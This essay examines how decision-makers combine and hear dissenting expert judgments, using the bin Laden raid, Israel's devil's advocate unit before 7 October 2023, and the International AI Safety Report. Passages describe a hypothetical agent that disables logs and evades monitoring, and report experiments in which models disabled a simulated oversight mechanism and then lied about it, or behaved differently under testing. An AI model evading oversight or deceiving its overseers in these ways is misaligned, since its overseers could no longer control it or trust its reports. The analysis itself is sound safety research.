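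The discussion frustrated the president, who complained of "probabilities that disguised uncertainty" and called the question a flip of the coin. A few days after the raid, he described it as "a 55/45 situation" in the American Presidency Project's *Interview With Steve Kroft on CBS "60 Minutes"* (2011). He later said in CNN's *We Got Him* (2016) that the odds had probably been 50/50.

In those meetings Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, called the raid a 51–49 decision. Ahmad (2020), in *Obama was ‘50-50’ certain about OBL’s presence in Abbottabad*, shows from the president's memoir that she was weighing the risks of a raid, so 51 per cent was not her estimate of the chance that bin Laden was there. Someone could be 80 per cent sure of his presence and still find the raid a close call.

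### Combining the numbers

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the president should have treated the estimates as a lottery. Suppose one urn has 40 per cent red marbles and another has 80 per cent. If you must draw from one without knowing which it is, your chance of a red marble is 60 per cent. If you have reason to think it is twice as likely to be the 80 per cent urn, the chance is 67 per cent. By the same logic, the president should have averaged the advisers' estimates, weighting each by its credibility.

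The plain average of four of the reported figures (40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent) is 69 per cent. The other rows below show how much the result changes with the method.

| Method | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 69% |
| Half weight for the 40 and the 95 | 69% |
| Leave out the 40 | 78% |
| Leave out the 95 | 60% |
| Treat the four as separate evidence, starting from 50% | 99% |

None of these methods gives 50 per cent. To reach that figure, the president would have had to give the 40 per cent estimate about three-quarters of the weight and divide the rest equally among the other three. Friedman and Zeckhauser suspect that he leaned towards caution, or fell back on fifty-fifty as people often do when a question seems complicated. They would have given the red team's slanted figure less weight than the others.

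In *The Point Of Probabilities*, the economist John Kay disagrees with their reading. He thinks the president meant only that he had to decide without knowing, not that the probability was 0.5. The remark fits either interpretation. The ambiguity probably made little difference to the decision, since the president ordered the raid while describing the odds as about even, and a higher figure would only have strengthened the case for it.

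The last row of the table shows an easy mistake. Multiplying together the odds of four advisers who have read the same file counts that file four times. Averaging, though, is wrong when each adviser knows something the others don't. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5 per cent chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 per cent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40. The average is 35 per cent, but if the two clues are independent, somebody who knows both should, by Bayes' rule, put the chance at about 84 per cent. The analysts should share what they know before anyone combines their numbers.

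Averaging also gives advisers a reason to exaggerate. A team leader who believed 80 per cent but said 95 would raise the average of four estimates by almost four percentage points. Friedman and Zeckhauser accept that no procedure removes this temptation, and suggest appointing a "synthesizer" who judges how credible each estimate is instead of adding a new one. With a synthesizer, the president would have received a single probability.

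A single figure would have been clearer, but it would have hidden a contestable judgment from the president. How much the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons should lower confidence in the Abbottabad intelligence is not a technical question, and a president might reasonably want to decide it himself. His advisers could have told him in one sentence that the probability was about 69 per cent, that the low figure came from people asked to be sceptical, and that the high one came from the head of the hunt for bin Laden.

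### When the spread matters

Friedman and Zeckhauser think the width of a probability range is irrelevant to a choice that has to be made now. Ranges of 50 to 70 per cent and 20 to 100 per cent both have a midpoint of 60, so they should lead to the same action if nothing favours one part of the range. Many people would rather bet on known odds than on vague ones, a preference called ambiguity aversion, which Friedman and Zeckhauser regard as a mistake. But in a later paper with the psychologist Jennifer Lerner, they acknowledge that one can defend such caution in decisions about using force, much as a jury should want reliable evidence as well as a high probability of guilt.

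The range matters more if the decision-maker can wait. He then needs to know how far the estimate might move, which Friedman and Zeckhauser call its responsiveness. They describe three situations in which the probability today is 70 per cent, but which differ in what the next month could bring. To put values on them, suppose a raid is worth 10 if bin Laden is there and −10 if he is not, so that raiding now is worth 4 on average. Suppose also that the president will call off the raid if the probability falls below 50 per cent, and that the opportunity is worth nothing if bin Laden escapes in the meantime.

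| Where the estimate may stand in a month | Average value if the president waits | Highest risk of escape worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 60, 70 or 80%, equally likely | 4.0 | none |
| 0% (5% chance), 50% (20%) or 80% (75%) | 4.5 | 11% |
| 0% (15% chance), 70% (50%) or 100% (35%) | 5.5 | 27% |

The real case seems to have been close to the first row. Rasmussen recalls that Leon Panetta, the CIA's director, told the president that intelligence collection was probably near its limit for the near term. McRaven calculated that if the helicopters did not go in early May, rising temperatures would ground the mission for about four months. Some advisers still wanted another month or two of intelligence, and the president answered that bin Laden might slip away. He could not tell from the spread of 40 to 95 per cent whether waiting would help, because the advisers disagreed about how to read the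 evidence they had, and another month of similar evidence might have left them just as far apart.

### What the doubts changed

Advisers raised the rival explanations, a separate team tested them, the president heard them, and they affected the plan. A hypothesis can be dropped at any of these four stages. Bombing the compound would have put no Americans at risk on the ground, but it might have destroyed any proof of who had lived there. According to Morell, the president also made the raid a covert action so that the government could deny it if bin Laden was absent and the team got out undetected.

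A single probability that bin Laden was in the compound left out who might live there if he didn't, and the consequences of a raid depended on that. Raiding the house of another al-Qaeda commander would have been embarrassing but useful. The president worried about finding a wealthy prince from Dubai. The average estimate left a 31 per cent chance that bin Laden was absent, which covered both possibilities, and none of the published accounts reports how the advisers divided it.

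The outcome is only weak evidence of who judged best. The team leader's 95 per cent was closest to the truth, but Morell's 60 per cent was also above 50. Distinguishing a well-founded 95 per cent from a lucky one requires a long record of such estimates.

### Numbers and words in experiments

Many intelligence officers would have preferred to give the president the likelihood in words rather than numbers. In 2015 the Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts not to state likelihood in percentages. A common fear is that numbers look scientific, so an official who reads "65 per cent" will act more readily than one who reads "likely".

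*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this on 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel, and on about 3,000 members of the public. In the first experiment, people read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Half saw the risks in words and half in percentages. All of them then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for taking the action and for waiting for more information.

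There was no sign that giving people numbers instead of words made them more willing to act. Among the 208 officials who read all three scenarios, numbers made no significant difference to overall support for action (a fall of 0.10 points), though support for one version of the rescue fell by 0.92. The other 199 officials read only that version. Their average support for acting fell from 5.33 with words to 4.52 with numbers, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. Members of the public also became more cautious when given numbers.

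It is less clear that numbers make people think harder about risk, because the two versions may not have described the same risks. In the rescue scenario, one version called harm to civilians "unlikely" and the other gave it a 35 per cent chance. But people normally take "unlikely" to mean about 16 per cent, according to a review that Friedman and colleagues cite for another purpose. The same review puts "likely" at 69 per cent and "very likely" at 85, where the experiment used 65 and 80. Someone who read the words in the usual way would therefore have thought the mission safer and more promising than someone who saw the numbers. The extra caution among people given numbers may have been a correct response to worse odds. The researchers leave open why it occurred.

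Their second experiment gives some support to the critics of numbers. The 208 officials and half of the public sample answered 35 questions, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, by giving either a percentage or one of seven phrases. Officials who used percentages had error scores 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, or 6 to 8 per cent worse under other ways of converting the phrases to numbers. Their estimates were further from 50 per cent than the evidence justified. The weakest forecasters accounted for most of the gap, and the better half showed no significant difference. A ministry that wants numbers from its experts should probably first check how well those experts estimate probabilities.

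Expressing probabilities in words can also mislead. *Value of Precision*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, recounts that in 1961 the American military chiefs privately gave the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs about a 30 per cent chance of success, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable. Official word lists only partly solve the problem. Under the ranges in Directive 203, Morell's 60 per cent and the majority's 80 are both "likely", which would hide the main disagreement about Abbottabad. The review team's 40 to 60 per cent would stretch from "unlikely" to "likely" and look like a serious split.

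In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built lists of probability terms from evidence about what people take each term to mean. Readers understood these lists better than the ones used by American and British intelligence and by the United Nations climate panel. But no list of seven phrases can distinguish between very small risks. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million.

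The largest recent study of officials, Friedman's *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), tested the judgment of 1,894 national security officials and found them overconfident, but two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. Working analysts may differ, since an earlier study found real intelligence estimates somewhat underconfident. None of this research shows what a president does with four conflicting probabilities, because officials in the 2017 experiment saw only one figure or phrase for each risk.

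### One building and an ill-defined dispute

Everyone in the Situation Room meant the same thing by "bin Laden is in the compound". The claim was already true or false, and it could be checked. McRaven had a six-foot-two commando lie beside the body to judge its height, and DNA tests confirmed that it was bin Laden. Disputed claims about AI rarely have these advantages. Friedman (2025) notes that even in national security the line between success and failure is often subjective, which makes it hard to judge whether anyone was too optimistic.

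Suppose two experts assess the ministry's invoice agent, and one gives a 40 per cent chance that it is misaligned while the other gives 10. The first expert uses "misaligned" to mean that the agent will switch off a log whenever logging slows its work. The second means that it has a lasting aim of its own and will hide it. They may agree completely about the agent. The average of their estimates is 25 per cent, well above the ministry's threshold of about 5.5, but the ministry can't use it because it combines estimates for two different claims and isn't the probability of either.

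Friedman and Zeckhauser advise breaking open questions into parts with yes-or-no answers. The ministry's costs depend on whether the agent will evade monitoring again somewhere important, so each expert could estimate the chance that it will disable or bypass any log within 90 days after the engineers correct its permissions. Those estimates could be averaged and later scored. The method assumes that someone can list the possible answers in advance, which is doubtful for a technology that keeps changing. For such cases, some researchers prefer measures like Belief and Plausibility, which separate support for a hypothesis from a lack of evidence against it.

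The narrower question would also be harder to settle than whether bin Laden was in the compound, which DNA confirmed. An agent that was good at evading monitoring could produce 90 days of clean logs, and the ministry would have no equally decisive test to tell it from a harmless one.

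## Israel's devil's advocate unit before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 thousands of fighters from Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence into southern Israel. At least 1,195 people died, and the attackers took another 251 hostage. Israel's military intelligence directorate, known as Aman, had a permanent unit whose job was to argue against Aman's assessments. The unit's head later wrote that he had warned four times in the three weeks before the attack that Hamas would soon start a confrontation.

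### Why Israel made dissent permanent

The unit was created after Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with a joint attack in October 1973. Aman's leaders had believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft able to neutralise the Israeli air force. Uri Bar-Joseph, in *בין שני כישלונות* ("Between Two Failures", 2025), shows that their analysts did not all agree. Several branch heads thought the evidence pointed to war, and the officer responsible for Egyptian politics spent a week trying to convince his colleagues. But Eli Zeira, the head of Aman, told the prime minister's inner circle that he did not expect war and did not mention the disagreement, so the rival hypothesis was lost at stage 3, between the analysts and the summary.

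After a commission led by the chief justice, Shimon Agranat, investigated the failures of 1973, Aman set up a unit that could bypass its hierarchy. Yosef Kuperwasser, who ran Aman's research division until 2006, describes the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). He says it criticises the analysts' papers, writes about disasters that nobody in the defence establishment expects, and sends its memos directly to Aman's director and all major decision-makers. If the doubters in 1973 had been allowed to send such memos, they could have reached the cabinet without Zeira's help.

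Israelis call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". According to *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"; Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), the unit reverses the prevailing assessment and collects every observation and argument that supports the reversed version, ignoring whatever contradicts it. Senior readers then weigh two complete cases, as a judge would. In the book's example, the prevailing assessment is that Hamas does not intend to start a round of fighting next summer, and the unit would argue that it does.

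The unit has also used other methods, including the "shadow" method, in which its staff study the same intelligence as the main analysts and report what they really think. A reader therefore needs to know which method produced a memo to tell whether it gives the staff's own view.

Kuperwasser described the unit's officers as extremely experienced and respected by the analysts. Tamir Hayman, who led Aman from 2018 to 2021, turned the unit into a civilian body, according to INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the 2023 book. Hanauer and Connell (2024) found in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* that the unit consisted of one civilian employee and a few reservists by the time of the attack. That is very few people to challenge assessments of Iran, Lebanon, Syria, the West Bank and Gaza.

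### The belief that Hamas was deterred

In September 2022 Aharon Haliva, then head of Aman, publicly predicted that Gaza would stay quiet for at least five years. He and most senior officials thought that Hamas wanted to govern Gaza and improve its economy, and that the fighting of May 2021 had taught it to avoid another war. Bar-Joseph adds two beliefs that supported this view. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu saw Hamas's rule in Gaza as a useful counterweight to the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank. Intelligence officers were also confident that their surveillance would reveal any preparations for a Hamas attack in time, which made it seem safe to leave the other beliefs untested.

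Some of the evidence that Hamas was deterred was weak. Hamas had stayed out of several clashes between Israel and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, most recently in May 2023. It would have done so if it feared Israel, but also if it was saving its strength for a large attack, so its restraint had little diagnostic value.

Israel also had Hamas's attack plan in advance. *Questions Remain About Leadership Failures in the Aftermath of Oct. 7* (Ben-Zur, 2026) reports that officials knew from 2016 that Hamas was thinking of raiding Israeli towns and bases, and that they received updates in 2018 and 2022. The Israelis called the later versions "Jericho Wall". The plan was to defeat the army division guarding Gaza and seize towns in the south, and the attack largely followed it. Michel Wyss, in CTC Sentinel (2024), cites an Israeli television report that Haliva and three other generals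 had seen the document but that neither the army's top leadership nor Netanyahu had. Officers in the Gaza division thought the plan was an aspiration beyond Hamas's abilities.

### The junior analysts

In July 2023 a sergeant in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, noticed that a Hamas exercise closely followed the Jericho Wall plan. *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024) reports that when colleagues played the plan down, the sergeant, known in the press as V, answered that it was a plan to start a war and "not just a raid on a village". A lieutenant colonel replied to one of her warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me," but she kept writing. Shortly before the attack she e-mailed several officers, including the Gaza division's intelligence officer, that "the sword is coming", according to The Jerusalem Post.

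Other people also saw warning signs. Young women soldiers who watched the border through cameras reported men studying the fence with maps, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. A commander threatened one of them with a court martial if she kept talking "nonsense". *Israeli Intelligence Misses Again* (Harding, 2024) also describes a Unit 8200 report on Hamas's raid training, which mentioned a plan to take 200 to 250 hostages. A junior officer in the Gaza division recognised the report's importance on 1 October but discussed it only with people of lower rank.

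The division's intelligence officer called the idea of a broad attack "pompous" and "not serious". He did not mention it when the army's chief of staff visited the division about a month before the war.

### The four warnings

The unit head's account comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December 2023, which Israel's Channel 12 made public the following month. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarises it. He circulated written notes on 21 and 26 September, and wrote that both had gone to "all decision-makers in the military and the political echelon". He made the same case in a speech at Aman's annual strategic assessment on 26 September, and again the next day at a weekly discussion before Aman's director.

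He argued that Hamas would soon launch a confrontation because the strategic situation was turning against it. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority was showing signs of recovery. The published extracts cover this motive but do not mention Jericho Wall, an invasion or a date. According to the Channel 12 headline, as Hanauer and Connell translate it, he imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which suggests something much smaller than what happened. Israel's National Security Council had already mentioned increased motivation for kidnappings in a travel advisory on 31 August.

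| | Unit head | Sergeant V. |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Hamas will soon start a confrontation | Hamas has rehearsed its invasion plan and can carry it out |
| Grounds | Saudi talks, recovery of the Palestinian Authority | Exercises that matched Jericho Wall |
| Date | "Soon" | None, though the last e-mail was urgent |
| Readers | Decision-makers in the army and government, by his account | Intelligence officers, including the Gaza division's |

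He was right about the direction of events and about the timing, since the attack came ten days after his last warning. But he did not come close to predicting its form or size. A reader who believed every word of his warnings would probably have expected rockets or an attempt to kidnap a few soldiers.

The account also needs caution because the letter is the recollection of a man with a reason to show that he had done his job, and the notes are not public. Wagner suspects that somebody chose the leaks about military intelligence to keep attention on the army's failures. Bar-Joseph, who could draw on the official inquiries, concludes that nobody of middle or senior rank in the intelligence community is known to have challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. He does not discuss the unit head's claim, perhaps because he does not count an officer whose job was to disagree. If so, the omission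 would be a small example of how people discount such officers. The dates and audiences in the letter are specific enough for a state inquiry to check, but in February 2026 Ben-Zur was still calling for one.

### What the inquiries found

The army published the findings of its own review in February 2025 (Roll, 2025, *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?*). Bar-Joseph quotes its conclusion that intelligence had failed for years, at many levels and in several organisations, to understand Hamas's strategy, abilities and plans. The review identified several moments when new information could have led analysts to question the belief in deterrence. It blamed a research culture that lacked criticism, doubt and argument, even though the army had employed people to supply all three since the 1970s.

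The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, published the main findings of its inquiry the same year. It reported that its network of human sources in Gaza had been badly damaged in 2018, and that the division of responsibility for warning of war had not kept up with Hamas's growth from a terrorist group into something like an army. The inquiry recommended leaving warnings of war to the military. Experts still disagree about who had been responsible for these warnings. Ben-Zur writes that it was mainly the Shin Bet, and Bar-Joseph that it was mainly Aman.

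They also disagree about whether better analysis could have helped. Bar-Joseph thinks the failure was basically in collection, because nobody obtained firm information that Hamas had decided to carry out its plan. Kuperwasser, in *הסערה המושלמת* ("The Perfect Storm"), replies in effect that the information was there and that analysts and leaders misread it. He now wants Aman to rethink how it trains analysts and checks their work.

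The evidence supports each of them on a different point. Israel knew a good deal about Hamas's capabilities but little about its decisions. Some of that ignorance was Israel's own doing, because about a year before the attack Unit 8200 had stopped listening to the walkie-talkies that Hamas fighters used in their exercises.

### Where the hypothesis was lost

If the unit head's account is accurate, his hypothesis reached officials and changed nothing, which looks like a stage 4 failure. But nobody had tested his case before it reached them. The *ipcha* method leaves out contrary evidence by design, so it can supply a rival hypothesis but can't show how well the evidence supports it. The main failure was at stage 2, because the more important hypothesis, that Hamas was ready to carry out Jericho Wall, never reached the top. V. raised it, and her superiors dismissed it as fantasy.

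An analyst could have tested whether Hamas was preparing to carry out the plan by listing the steps it would need to take first and comparing them with the exercises, the activity at the fence and the report on hostages. Wagner argues that analysts who set such warnings aside should have to show which hypotheses they eliminated and what evidence might support the minority view. He adds that Aman's analysts tend to distrust structured techniques and prefer intuition and experience. In the early hours of 7 October, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, made the first known request from a senior officer for a sceptical look at Gaza.

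The unit head's argument about intent also complemented V.'s evidence of capability, since an old formula that Wyss cites treats a threat as intent multiplied by capability. The unit head could write to anyone, but V. could reach only officers who didn't believe her. There is no sign in the published accounts that either knew of the other's work.

### Expected dissent or vague warnings

One explanation for the silence that met the four warnings is that a devil's advocate is expected to disagree. If the unit would have written a memo whether or not war was coming, the fact that it wrote one should hardly change a minister's estimate, as with the verdict of the pessimists chosen for Team B. The memo's arguments might change it, but a busy minister may not read far enough to judge them.

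People who worked in the unit knew about the problem. Sternberg and colleagues warn that criticising one subject too often makes analysts doubt the critic's objectivity, while writing too little makes everyone forget the unit exists. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, a former head of the unit, told them that it was much worse at persuading than at analysing, because opponents could attack its ideas as mere hypotheses.

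But Israeli leaders also disregarded warnings from people who had not been assigned to argue the opposing view. Between March and July 2023 Aman sent Netanyahu four letters warning that Israel's internal conflict over judicial reform was weakening its power to deter enemies. In July the head of the Shin Bet gave him a strategic warning of war by telephone. Netanyahu continued with the reform and suggested that people were exaggerating the importance of such warnings. V. and the border observers plainly meant what they wrote, and their warnings were disregarded too. A tendency to take routine dissent less seriously can't explain why leaders disregarded any of these warnings.

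The other explanation is that the unit's warnings were too general. Israel had fought in Gaza in May 2021, August 2022 and May 2023, so a warning of "a confrontation soon" would not have greatly surprised a commander and did not tell him or her what to do. Wyss draws on the political scientist Erik Dahl, who argues that broad strategic warnings are easy to obtain but seldom lead to action, while precise tactical warnings are useful but rare. An earlier scare had made matters worse. Hamas had reportedly planned to attack at Passover in spring 2023 but called it off when it saw Israeli forces move, and the army recorded a false alarm.

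Specific warnings were sometimes dismissed. According to a television report that Wagner describes, a new Shin Bet source gave details of the attack, including its date, two months ahead, and the service judged them not meaningful. But most of the specific warnings never got past people who had no power to move troops, and the officials who had that power received general ones.

On balance, the four warnings failed more because they were vague than because of their author's role, though a better-worded memo might still have failed. Hanauer and Connell doubt that any number of extra staff would have helped the unit convince leaders who did not want to be convinced. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) goes further, arguing that civilian leaders' political priorities determine whether they challenge, discount or ignore a warning. Netanyahu's response to the letters fits that argument, but V.'s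 case fits it less well because V.'s warnings never reached a politician.

Even a vague warning was reason enough for steps that took little effort, such as having analysts reread Jericho Wall or resume listening to the walkie-talkies, though not for calling up the reserves. A battalion commander who fought on 7 October later said that one hour's notice would have changed everything for his unit.

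### Assigned and authentic dissent in experiments

In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (2001), the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared groups in which one member really held a minority view with groups in which somebody argued for it as a devil's advocate. Real dissenters led the others to think more widely about the problem, while devil's advocates tended to make people think of more reasons for the view they already held.

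That might have happened only because the listeners assumed the advocate privately agreed with them. To test this, *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group either did not know what the advocate believed, knew he disagreed with the case he was making, or knew he agreed with it. Groups with a real dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Even an advocate who believed his own case was less effective than a real dissenter when the group knew he had been assigned the role.

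These results are compatible with the evidence for devil's advocacy in Coulthart's review of structured techniques, since a role-played challenge can be better than no challenge but worse than real disagreement. They also suggest that the Israeli unit would not solve its problem just by adding "the author believes this" to a memo. But the experiments measured people's ideas and solutions, and did not establish whether those people would have predicted an attack more accurately.

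The effect could be stronger or weaker in an intelligence service than in a laboratory group. The laboratory participants met briefly, faced no enemy trying to deceive them, and had no careers at stake in the answer. Aman's analysts had known for years that the unit existed to contradict them, so they may have discounted its arguments more heavily than strangers would after one conversation. But the unit's staff could read secret files and spend weeks on a case, and a strong written argument may persuade even readers who doubt its author's sincerity.

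The largest difference is that everyone in a small group hears the dissenter, whereas in an army a real dissenter may be a sergeant whose e-mail goes to the officer she is contradicting. Nemeth's experiments show how people respond to dissent once they have heard it, but V.'s difficulty was getting heard. Aman let any analyst write a "different opinion" memo disagreeing with his or her own department, but Kuperwasser noted in 2007 that analysts seldom did so.

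A permanent unit with the right to write to ministers might therefore do more good by looking for people who already disagree than by inventing disagreements. It could check their evidence and send it to ministers under their names. In the ministry with the invoice agent, the unit would ask whether any engineer privately suspects misalignment and, if one does, give the minister that engineer's reasons.

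## The International AI Safety Report and its record of differing views

In 2024, the rules of the International AI Safety Report gave its advisers a right to dissent. One of the 32 advisers used it in the first edition. Analysts in Israeli military intelligence had a similar right to write a memo disagreeing with their own department, and they also seldom used it.

The review is now called the International AI Safety Report. Governments asked for it at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

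### Who writes it and who decides

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first two editions. Each participating country nominates one member of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts but does not write them. Bengio appoints the writers and has the final say over the scope and wording. The writers may not recommend policies and should acknowledge "where and why" experts disagree.

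No government can strike out a finding under these rules. But the account of what experts disagree about depends heavily on Bengio, who has himself warned of catastrophe from AI. When someone objects, he and his staff first try to bring the panel to a consensus. If they fail, he decides. Members who still disagree with the near-final text may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix.

Under the rules, only panel members can put an objection to a passage on record. The review's senior advisers cannot. In 2025 and 2026 these advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who doubts such warnings.

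### Two entries from Ireland

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists the differing views on page 86, between Bengio's closing note and the glossary. Both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland.

Seoighe thought the report's tone "excessively negative". The report stated that the future of AI was not predetermined, but he feared that its language made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore take less notice of it. In his other entry, he asked for future editions to cover how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and which regulations might limit the harm. He also considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

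Neither entry disputes a scientific finding. The contributors to the same edition said they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but an official who turned to page 86 to learn what the experts disagreed about would have concluded that they agreed on almost everything.

Part of the explanation may be that a dissent note has to disagree with a specific judgment. The 2002 estimate on Iraq gave a judgment on the nuclear programme, so the State Department could reply that it was not convinced. The interim edition mostly described the range of opinion instead. On the pace of progress, for example, it reported that some experts thought a slowdown by far the most likely and that others thought extremely rapid progress possible or likely, which would give neither group much to dispute.

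A short list could therefore mean that the main text already covered the differing views adequately. It could also mean that government nominees dislike disagreeing in print, or that they had too little time, since the whole edition took about six months. Readers cannot tell which from the list alone. When a text attributes views to "some experts" and "others", readers also don't learn how many people hold each view, which they need to know to avoid false balance.

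### Later editions have no such list

The next edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), lists no section of differing views in its contents pages, and neither does the 2026 edition. The rules also allowed differing views in footnotes, but an official would have to search more than 200 pages of the 2025 edition to find any.

The UK government (2025) states that the January 2025 edition followed the agreed procedures, so panel members still had the right to dissent. Those procedures covered only the first two publications. In describing how they produced the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues write that they considered reviewers' feedback and used it "where appropriate", but they mention no option to record a dissent. They also describe the disagreement more mildly. The 2025 edition repeated the line about questions "minor and major", while in the 2026 introduction the contributors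 "differ on some points".

The 2025 edition opens with a new passage explaining that AI helps people to be more effective in most applications, possibly in response to Seoighe's complaint about tone. The 2026 edition moves away from his other request, about topics. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, partly because a new United Nations panel would cover AI's wider effects.

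The United States nominated a panel member for the first two editions but declined to back the third, for which Bengio and colleagues count 29 nominating nations. When a country does not take part, the report does not record whether it disagreed with anything or what its objections were.

### Loss of control at three lengths

Few officials would look for disagreement in an appendix anyway, so it matters more how much of it the summaries keep. Loss of control is a good test because experts are so divided about it. The term means scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The 2026 edition covers loss of control in an eight-page chapter, a box of six points at the start of that chapter, and three sentences of the executive summary.

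In the chapter, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider outcomes as bad as human extinction plausible, while others find them implausible, either because they think AI systems will never become capable enough or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. The chapter then sets out three conditions for losing control: the systems must be able to undermine human control, they must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy them where they have the access to do serious damage.

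| What the reader learns | Chapter | Box | Executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some experts take human extinction seriously | Yes | Yes | No |
| Others consider loss of control implausible | Yes | Yes | No |
| Why the sceptics think so | Yes | No | No |
| Three conditions for losing control | Yes | Briefly | Capability only |
| Evidence comes mostly from laboratory tests | Yes | No | No |
| Current systems are not capable enough | Yes | Yes | Yes |
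| Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The box drops the sceptics' reasons, so an official who reads it learns that some experts are unconvinced but not what would convince them. The executive summary drops both positions, which is a stage 3 loss.

The same executive summary says that some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. One similar sentence would have been enough to cover the disagreement about loss of control, so lack of space is a poor excuse for omitting it. The half-page of highlights in the 2024 interim edition said that researchers debated the likelihood of losing control, and attributed their differences to how fast they expected AI to improve and how they expected society to respond.

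The cut was less harmful than the one behind the 2002 white paper on Iraq, where the editors removed the caveats and kept the claims. The report's summary left out the alarming claim as well, and it says clearly that current systems lack the capabilities needed for loss of control. But it then says they are improving, which makes the risk look like a question of capability alone. A sceptic who trusts monitoring would disagree, as would anyone who thinks the danger depends on where people choose to deploy AI.

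The experiments and their limits are both left out. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The coin experiment shows how a system can learn a different aim from the one its developers intended, which is one way misalignment can arise. The oversight experiment is weaker evidence about misalignment, because the researchers had practically told the models to behave this way.

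Even the full chapter doesn't test the two positions against each other, though it contains several findings about whether monitoring would work. When models misbehaved in tests, they usually failed in basic ways or researchers detected them, as one would expect if the sceptics are right. Other findings count against the sceptics. Penalising such behaviour can lead models to produce outputs that evade monitoring, and models that recognise a test may behave differently in it. The findings are scattered over several pages, and the chapter doesn't discuss how likely each would be if monitoring were reliable.

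The 2025 Singapore Consensus, an international list of research priorities for AI safety, recommends structured analytical techniques for assessing AI risk and notes that people in the field rarely use them. The new edition, the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), has a separate section on assessing the risk of losing control. An unscored matrix like the one in Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, with the two positions as its hypotheses, would show which findings the dispute depends on.

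The 2026 edition also gives no probability for loss of control at any of the three lengths. The phrase "varies greatly" is too vague to show whether the disagreement would change a decision, which was what mattered in the invoice example. The writers worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on forecasts of AI capabilities, so they do not object to numbers in general.

### The evidence dilemma

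Bengio and colleagues organise the 2026 edition around what they call the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly. Governments that act early may entrench rules that don't work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, AI may cause harm before they act.

Whether to act now or wait depends partly on how likely the danger is to be real and how soon it could strike. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government can require safeguards now at a cost of 10, or wait a year to find out for certain whether the danger is real. Let *p* be the chance that it is real and *q* the chance that, if real, it causes a disaster costing 100 during that year. If the danger is real but no disaster happens, the government adopts the safeguards at the end of the year for the same 10. If the danger isn't real, waiting costs nothing. The average cost of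 waiting is therefore *p* × (100*q* + 10(1 − *q*)).

| Chance that the danger is real | Average cost of waiting | Act now if the chance of striking within the year exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 to 5 | never |
| 20% | 2 to 20 | 44% |
| 40% | 4 to 40 | 17% |

Somebody who puts the danger at 5 per cent should wait even if a real danger would certainly strike within the year. Somebody who puts it at 40 per cent should act unless that is fairly unlikely. The two could agree completely about the evidence dilemma and still want opposite policies, because they disagree about the likelihood. The executive summary explains the dilemma and leaves out the disagreement that would decide it. (The calculation also flatters waiting, since a year of research on AI seldom ends in certainty.)

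The review is subject to the same delay it describes. The 2025 edition was completed on 5 December 2024, and before it came out OpenAI announced test results from its o3 model. Bengio, the chair, added a signed note near the front. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, one that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach, and he advised readers to bear this in mind when reading the risk assessments. The note is a good example of an expert correcting himself where officials will see it. It also shows that the chair can display his views much more prominently than a panel member, whose signed opinion appeared on page 86 in 2024.

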